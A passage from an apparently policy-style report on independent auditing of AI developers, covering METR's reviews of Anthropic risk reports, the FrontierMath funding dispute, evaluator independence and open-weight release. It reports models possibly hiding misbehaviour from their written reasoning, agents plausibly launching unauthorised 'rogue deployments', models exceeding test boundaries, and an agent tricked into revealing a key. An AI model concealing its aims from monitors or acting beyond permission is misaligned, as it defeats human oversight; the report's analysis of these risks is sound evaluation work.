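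| Records of computing use | Often the GPU-hours for the main runs | An account of all the developer's computing |
| Governance records | Very little | Minutes, release checklists, objections and the replies to them |
| Staff interviews | Nothing | Permission for staff to talk in private |
| Security and incidents | Very little | Who can change files, what has gone wrong, how the developer stores users' data |

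For a released model, an outsider may therefore have nearly all the technical access that AAL-3 calls for, while knowing less about the organisation than an AAL-1 auditor would. Because each level covers both technical access and knowledge of the organisation, a developer that has published every file but answers no questions hasn't reached even the lowest one. To reach AAL-1, the non-profit would only need to supply an organisation chart, a list of key staff, some documents on the system and the decisions behind it, and signed statements about its training, and let the auditors interview a few people.

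AAL-2 takes more preparation because auditors need records made at the time of each decision. The non-profit could start a release log now. For every model it trains, including those it abandons, it would record who decided whether to release it, which results they had seen, who objected and what happened next. Recording this at the time takes almost no effort and is more reliable than asking people to remember it two years later.

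Publishing a model's weights also removes the reason to steal them, but an intruder could still replace the files before release, slip harmful examples into the training data, copy an unreleased model, or read the questions that patients typed into the website. Public files give evaluators little help in judging these risks.

The price may be a larger obstacle than the paperwork. At the estimated rates, an AAL-1 audit would have cost LawZero 1% to 2% of the nearly $30 million it started with, which is affordable. A volunteer group like the early EleutherAI could not have paid for one. If a developer publishes everything, auditors don't have to arrange secure access, but they still need weeks of expert time.

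### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has done some of the deepest outside reviews so far. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked that argument between August and October.

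Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also had the company fill in a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen.

The checklist led to a correction. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model penalised for writing about misbehaviour may learn to misbehave without writing about it, which would make its reasoning poor evidence of what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. METR caught this honest mistake only because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found.

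METR had less success checking Anthropic's claims independently. To check for misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

Overall, METR agreed that the risk was low. A draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without stating them in its reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. That description is accurate, though three of the paper's authors work at METR.

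In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish employees who put the chance at 40% from those who put it at zero.

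Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Still, questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can lower the number of such answers but not raise it. One of the five still had not answered the question directly after the follow-up, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no".

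METR also thought the argument overlooked partial automation. If AI systems ran every experiment while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enough to bring the same dangers as full automation.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of science. Readers who learn only that METR agreed would miss how weak the company's case was. Evidence from public use is also unavailable when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model.

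METR published one review of the section as it stood and another that accounted for Anthropic's expected corrections. It recommends the first, which keeps the miscounted answer on the record. Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

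### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI agents in its own work. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow within months.

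Evaluators with only public access could not have reached that conclusion, because it depends on unreleased models and on how well each company monitors them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. METR is judging its own work, but the access was unusual. The companies could decide which of their non-public information the public report could contain, but they had no right to approve the report itself.

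Until a company approved the use of its information, it could still avoid embarrassment by leaving the study without any public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew after a bad result or never took part. Dye described this problem, in which a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. Announcing the participants at the start would solve it, as the Anthropic reviews showed, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

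METR acknowledges other compromises. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned them in the report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But the absence of criticism on a point doesn't show that a company did well on it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026.

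### What access costs

Evaluators who get deep access give up some of their freedom to speak. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers testing a model may see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions, because even saying "we don't have access to that model" reveals something. Staff may not base comments about a company on non-public information. Someone with an ordinary account can post a dangerous answer the day they find it, but an evaluator may have to wait for permission to disclose even a more serious finding.

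Evaluators with access to AI models also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key that let METR's software use AI companies' public models. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. The attacker found the site and asked one of the agents for the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often cause heavy use, and because the credits were a gift, so there was no bill to check.

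In May, hackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models began probing METR's systems. Around that time, a bug in a public METR website made it possible to query a database of unpublished test data, which included some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. The hackers had tried that part of the site, but METR and a security firm it hired found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

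The tests can cause harm too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries during tests of hacking ability. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so testing in a poorly sealed environment is more dangerous than ordinary use.

A fully open developer avoids much of this expense, since evaluators can't leak files that are already public. It faces the expense again once it withholds a model, as LawZero may well do with a full Scientist AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, reading rooms on the developer's premises and a log of every file an evaluator opens. These precautions take staff time that a small non-profit may not have.

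Even a good review can be out of date when it appears. METR received the material on automated research on 6 March 2026 and published its review nine weeks later, on 8 May. The review applied to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by then Anthropic had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the product's behaviour continuously. Open weights make part of this easier, because a file with the same hash is still the same model a year later, although the leadership and policies of the organisation that published it may have changed.

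### Guidance for evaluators and protection for uninvited testers

Outside evaluators can run some tests without secret documents. The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises third-party evaluators, including new ones with small budgets, to survey existing benchmarks and read some of the questions. It recommends rejecting any test so easy or so hard that all the models get similar scores, and checking that a test has enough questions to detect the difference they care about. The guide also allows evaluators to adapt their instructions to a model, but instructions fitted too closely to one set of questions can lead them to overstate what the model can do.

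The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, the special problems of testing AI agents, a model's tendencies as opposed to its abilities, studies of how much a model helps people cause harm, and how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow the whole guide and still have no basis for saying the medicines chatbot is safe to release.

Some of the most useful testers are uninvited. An independent researcher discovered the bug in METR's website, reported it privately and received a reward. Someone who tests an AI company's product with similar good intentions may lose their account or even be sued, because terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't bind companies,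 and it may not cover someone who is checking whether a product gives bad medical advice rather than looking for a security flaw.

Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create "safe harbours" that protect good-faith testers who follow established good practice. They want the protection to be narrow enough that victims can still hold someone liable if a test causes damage. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues had asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

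Open weights remove most of the problem, because a researcher who runs the medicines chatbot on their own computer doesn't need an account, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 lets them test it however they like. The non-profit's website is different because it holds other people's conversations. The non-profit could publish a short policy that names the systems people may test, forbids them to read users' data, gives an address for reports, and promises not to sue or block anyone who follows the rules. That promise wouldn't bind the company that hosts the site or exempt anyone from criminal law.

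### Who has to accept an outside review

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

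The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Each is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

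On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it was removed during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

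The Illinois audits start in 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), developers must hire an expert auditor each year who has no financial conflicts, and must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditors check whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework might pass.

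Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest a definition with three levels. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to send requests and read the answers. For a model with much greater abilities, they would need some access to its internals and substantial information about how it works. Full access would be suitable when the decision to release the model depends on their results.

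These duties and promises barely apply to a non-profit developer today. The White House accord is not binding and has only six signatories. The Illinois audit applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. A non-profit that owns a large AI company could meet these size thresholds, but LawZero could not on its present funding. Its whole award from Canada and Germany is about US$216 million, which would fall short of the revenue threshold even if it all arrived in one year and counted as revenue.

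Most open non-profit models are also too small. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the parameters times the tokens. For a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, trained on the full 5.9 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion = 1.1 × 10²⁴.

That is about a ninetieth of the Illinois threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) puts the EU AI Act's comparable threshold at 10²⁵, about nine times what such a model would need.

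For now, a non-profit developer will usually have an outside audit only if it volunteers or a funder insists. A funding contract could specify the assurance level, give the auditors the right to see unreleased models and governance records, and set a date for publishing their report.

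## Keeping evaluators independent of those they judge

A contract can oblige a developer to hire an auditor, but an auditor that depends on the developer has a reason to go easy on it. Readers of the audit often can't see that dependence. The best-documented example in AI is a mathematics benchmark that many people thought was independent.

### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a math benchmark with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. Existing models solved at most 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support that same day, in a footnote thanking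 the company.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch disclosed the ownership and access only after a contractor complained online in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. For interpreting the 25.2%, the access mattered more than the funding, because it meant OpenAI could look up answers.

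Epoch's account of its contract changed. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. According to the later clarification, Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It had asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, which would have let them decide whether to take part even without knowing the company's name.

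Epoch also had to correct its description of the held-out set. Besiroglu first said that OpenAI had not seen the set and that Epoch could therefore use it to verify results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on it. The safeguard therefore did not yet exist when OpenAI announced the score. Epoch's clarification described a set of 50 problems, not yet final, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

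OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and its staff denied using them to guide o3's development. Outsiders can't check either statement. A developer could keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose among versions of its model.

### Epoch's own test of o3

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch's results for the released model to 18 April 2025. The model solved about 10% of the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, gives several possible reasons for the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's. Epoch said its test used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI's may have used an older set of 180. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and run with less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had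 optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

If the newer set includes all the older problems, the change of set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. Even if it had failed every added problem, it would have scored about 16% on the full 290. The model version, the computing power or the test software must also have made a difference.

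The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested similar explanations and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Neither gap shows that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a score of 10% or less for o3, but the company's marketing featured 25.2%, which customers couldn't get from the model they were later sold.

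A held-out set allows a better test for unfair advantage, because a model whose developer has exploited its access should do better on the problems the developer has seen than on the rest. Epoch later built a harder set of research-level problems, Tier 4, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 and that the model solved eight in at least one of two runs: three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 that Epoch had held out (25%).

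This is the opposite of what cheating would produce. If access made no difference, the held-out problems would account for five or more of the eight solved problems about 18% of the time, so chance could explain the result. The result is evidence against a large advantage from access, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small one. It is not direct evidence about o3.

Researchers could also have found many of FrontierMath's errors sooner if the problems had been public. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems, so it was better placed than its rivals to tell whether a low score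 reflected a weak model or a wrong answer key.

### The ties that can bend a judgment

Payment is the most obvious tie between evaluators and the developers they judge. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please the client. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or collaborative work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, but not the sums, so readers can't tell how much Epoch would lose if one of them left. Epoch says most of its money comes from grants and donations. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a stake in the industry's success apart from any client work.

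AI companies can influence an evaluator that takes no money from them by controlling access to their models. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, but the companies give it model access and substantial free use. A company that dislikes a review can decline to take part in the next one, and the companies in METR's 2026 study could leave without public notice. A fully open developer can apply this pressure only through access to what it hasn't released.

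A company that owns a test has a say in who else may use it. Epoch was free to test any model on OpenAI's problems and publish the results, so it could report a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI had reported. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers, so a second evaluator couldn't check Epoch's work without the consent of a company whose models Epoch was scoring.

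Shared donors matter more for non-profit developers because they depend on grants. Epoch names everyone who has given it $70,000 or more. The listed donations with stated amounts total about $50 million, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch, in October 2026, was $22.7 million.

Suppose the non-profit behind the medicines chatbot also had a grant from Coefficient Giving and asked Epoch to test its model. Even if the donor said nothing, Epoch's staff would know that a bad result might embarrass the people who pay for most of their work. But a donor doesn't profit from the chatbot and may want to know whether its money was well spent, so it may welcome a critical report more than the developer would. Still, Epoch would find it hard to replace a donor of that size, and readers should know about the connection.

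Shared donors are hard to avoid because few funders support this work. METR and Epoch both name Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among their supporters, so a developer with a grant from either funder would share a donor with both evaluators. Government money can create the same tie. If a Canadian government body tested LawZero's guardrail, the Canadian government would be funding both the developer and the test.

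Movement of staff between evaluators and developers is harder to measure. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR competes with the leading AI companies to hire the people it needs. An evaluator's employee may therefore be judging a future employer. Former employees of a developer may be reviewing the work of friends, though they also know where to look for faults. People can also hold roles at both organisations, as with the evaluators' chief executives listed on LawZero's team page.

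### What happened in medicine and accounting

The best evidence that sponsorship affects results comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

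Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The comparison is also observational, because companies choose which products to study and may choose those most likely to succeed. But a better product can't explain why the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

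The standard checks for bias did not reveal the problem. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). A sponsor can run a careful trial and still favour its product by testing it against too low a dose of a rival drug. Similarly, an evaluator of AI models could follow every rule on preregistration and error bars and still use instructions that suit its client's model.

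Examiners paid by their clients may fail to report problems, as has happened in financial auditing. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, recounts how the energy company Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars before it went bankrupt in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose the errors. Auditors at the time often sold consulting to the companies they audited, and by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. A firm that upset a client could therefore lose more than the audit fee.

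Stock analysts had a similar conflict, because their banks wanted Enron's business. Less than a month before the bankruptcy filing, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its shares. These cases show how serious the failures can be, but not how common they are, because conflicted audits that went well are rarely written about.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by requiring disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that this can backfire. They recruited 147 Carnegie Mellon University students for an experiment on estimating the value of coins in six jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate answers. Advisors could examine each jar closely and suggested a value to the estimator.

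The researchers paid one group of advisors according to how accurately the estimators guessed the amount of money in the jars, which held $18.16 on average. They paid the other two groups more if the estimators guessed too high, and told the estimators about this incentive in only one of those two groups.

| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
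|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by about $2.50, but this didn't offset the $4 rise in the advice. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out. The increase in error was statistically significant, while the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

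Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty after giving a warning. A weakness of the coin experiment is that people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice.

Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that reduced this problem. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors wrote the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, while those paid for high guesses suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Cain reports a similar effect on earnings.

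Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the advisor was lying. Cain has a stake in this argument because he co-wrote the original experiments. But the argument applies to most evaluations, because an evaluator who is unconsciously lenient towards a client tells no obvious lie for readers to discount.

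The estimators also couldn't check the advice, which was a single number. If an AI evaluator publishes its questions, settings and logs, readers can recalculate the score instead of guessing how far to discount it. They can't do this when the questions are secret, as with FrontierMath, or when the evidence comes from confidential interviews. Independence therefore matters most in evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

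### Ways to pay for evaluation

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in larger and better-established industries, and sets out a policy for managing the resulting conflicts of interest.

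| Remedy | What it costs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator takes no payment from developers | Time spent raising money, and lower salaries than developers offer | Dependence on access and on donors |
| Donors give through a pooled fund | A manager's time, and less say for each donor | Dependence on the fund's manager |
| A third body assigns and pays the evaluator | A body to run the scheme, and a steady source of money | Dependence on that body, and job offers from developers |
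| The contract guarantees the right to publish | Some developers may refuse to take part or share less | Payment and the hope of another contract |
| Staff wait before moving between evaluator and developer | Fewer experienced people to hire | Payment, access and friendships |
| The evaluator owns the test | The full cost of creating it | Payment from anyone who buys access |

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. Barnes wrote that METR would accept donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Refusing this money has become more costly as AI companies have raised their pay, and Barnes described fundraising as a limit on how many researchers METR could hire. With fewer researchers,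 METR can do fewer reviews, so a strict rule may leave some developers without any independent examination.

METR also receives money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. A donor to such a fund can't easily threaten one evaluator, because the manager decides where the money goes. But pooling makes it harder for readers to find out who paid for a review. A fund could solve this by publishing its donors' names while keeping donors out of its decisions.

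The best evidence for assignment by a third body comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. In a randomised experiment, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks.

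Donors could set up a similar scheme for non-profit AI developers. Suppose 20 developers each receive $5 million a year, and their donors set aside 2% for audits. That $2 million would buy four basic (AAL-1) audits a year at $500,000 each, so each developer would be audited about once every five years. Annual audits for all 20 would take 10% of the grants. The donors could save money by reserving frequent audits for the developers whose systems could do the most harm. They would also have to let someone else pick the auditors, or the scheme would recreate the problem of shared donors.

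Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest created by job offers. Under American law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. AI evaluation is a much smaller field, and a long wait could keep out the people who know best how models are trained. A milder rule would bar an evaluator's employees from reviewing a company they recently left or are negotiating to join.

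Epoch changed its arrangements after the FrontierMath affair. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, launched in July 2026. Epoch alone owns it, and because the problems are unsolved, there is no list of solutions to leak. Programs called verifiers check whether proposed answers work. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help cover its costs, and in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* it promises uniform, non-exclusive access. The new terms remove OpenAI's control over the test, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, so Epoch still has a financial reason to keep it as a customer.

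A small non-profit can adopt several of these remedies in one contract. For the medicines chatbot, it could pay the evaluator in full before testing starts, announce the review publicly, let the evaluator own the questions, and give it the right to publish on a fixed date. The contract could let the developer remove only personal data and details that would help someone cause harm. The evaluator could then report a dangerous answer without losing anything under that contract, though it might still lose the next contract if the developer decides who gets it.

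## Deciding what to withhold to prevent misuse

An evaluator who is free to publish can warn the public that a model gives dangerous answers, but the warning doesn't make the model safer. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond within hours by adding a filter, closing accounts or switching the model off. A developer that has published the weights can only post a safer version and ask people to use it. People who want the dangerous answers can learn from the evaluator's report that the old version gives them, and they will keep that file.

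Openness therefore protects people better against mistakes than against misuse. When researchers showed that Olmo often guesses what a drug does from its name, honest users could start checking its answers. A warning like that doesn't stop someone who wants to use the model to hurt people.

### Why nobody can recall weights

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fact sheet for two open-weight models, warns that OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access once the models are released. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine without contacting the developer. Deleting the files from the website that hosts them doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

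A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. The report adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for ordinary work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

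A release can't be undone, so a developer that expects to learn something in the meantime that could change its decision has a reason to postpone it.

### Kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom (2017) separately assessed how several kinds of openness would affect people's ability to control very advanced AI and to share its benefits.

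He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Openness about what systems can do was mixed in his view, because it gives governments and the public time to prepare but may also spur competitors on.

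Bostrom worried most about sharing science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work before people can control it. A developer two years ahead can stop to do that work, but with only a month's lead it would be overtaken, perhaps by someone less careful. Bostrom thought openness added little to this risk while such systems were far off, because early discoveries would spread anyway before they mattered. A developer could therefore start open and close later, but he pointed out that a reversible policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share.

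His argument is mainly about races between developers, and his list has no separate entry for weights. The list is still useful to a non-profit that fears misuse because it separates decisions that developers often make together. A good reason to withhold weights does not justify withholding safety tests or the names of the people who made the decision.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

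*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would stop them. Publication helps attackers only if they couldn't have got the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it. It helps people most when they have enough skill to apply a discovery but not enough to make it themselves.

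Who a release helps depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea helps expert teams, working code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. By the earlier estimate, the computing used to produce Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, and anyone can download the result for free.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if a defence exists, and if the defence can spread. Publishing a software flaw tends to meet all three conditions, since programmers can often write a repair within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Publishing a flaw in a lock helps defenders less, because locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing nuclear engineering helps defenders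 even less, because a centrifuge design doesn't show them how to build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed AI closer to the locks, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Programs that detect AI-made material help only partly, since attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

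They reached this conclusion by analogy, without counting cases, and left out the benefits of publication other than security. Their framework gives different answers for different dangers. A model that finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. A model that helps someone make a pathogen with no vaccine would help attackers far more.

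### The case for release

Withholding a model also does harm that is harder to see, such as weakening outside scrutiny. Bostrom suggested that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because a model that can't do a task visibly fails, while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. If so, outsiders would improve a developer's safety work more than its other work. They may also care more about safety than the developer's own staff, who have more to gain from a capable product.

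Defenders also need models, because they can study an attacker's likely tools only if they have something similar. A hospital with its own copy of a model can test and correct it without waiting for the supplier. OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. The larger gpt-oss model did nearly as well as o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on a test built from realistic health conversations. A clinic could run the gpt-oss model itself, without sending patients' records to a company abroad.

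Release also spreads power. If a few companies hold all the strong models, they decide who may use them, for what, and at what price. They can change those terms later, and a customer who depends on a hosted model has to accept the change. Bostrom saw an advantage in openness because it would make a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI for itself.

Economists have not measured the benefits of open-weight models well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them, so they used an estimate that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. That estimate shows that openness has had economic benefits in software, but it gives at most a hint about AI.

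For most models these benefits easily outweigh the risk of misuse. Someone who wants to know a lethal dose doesn't need the medicines chatbot, because pharmacology textbooks list toxic doses. The decision is hard when a model gives serious help with something terrible and people can't easily get that help elsewhere.

### GPT-2

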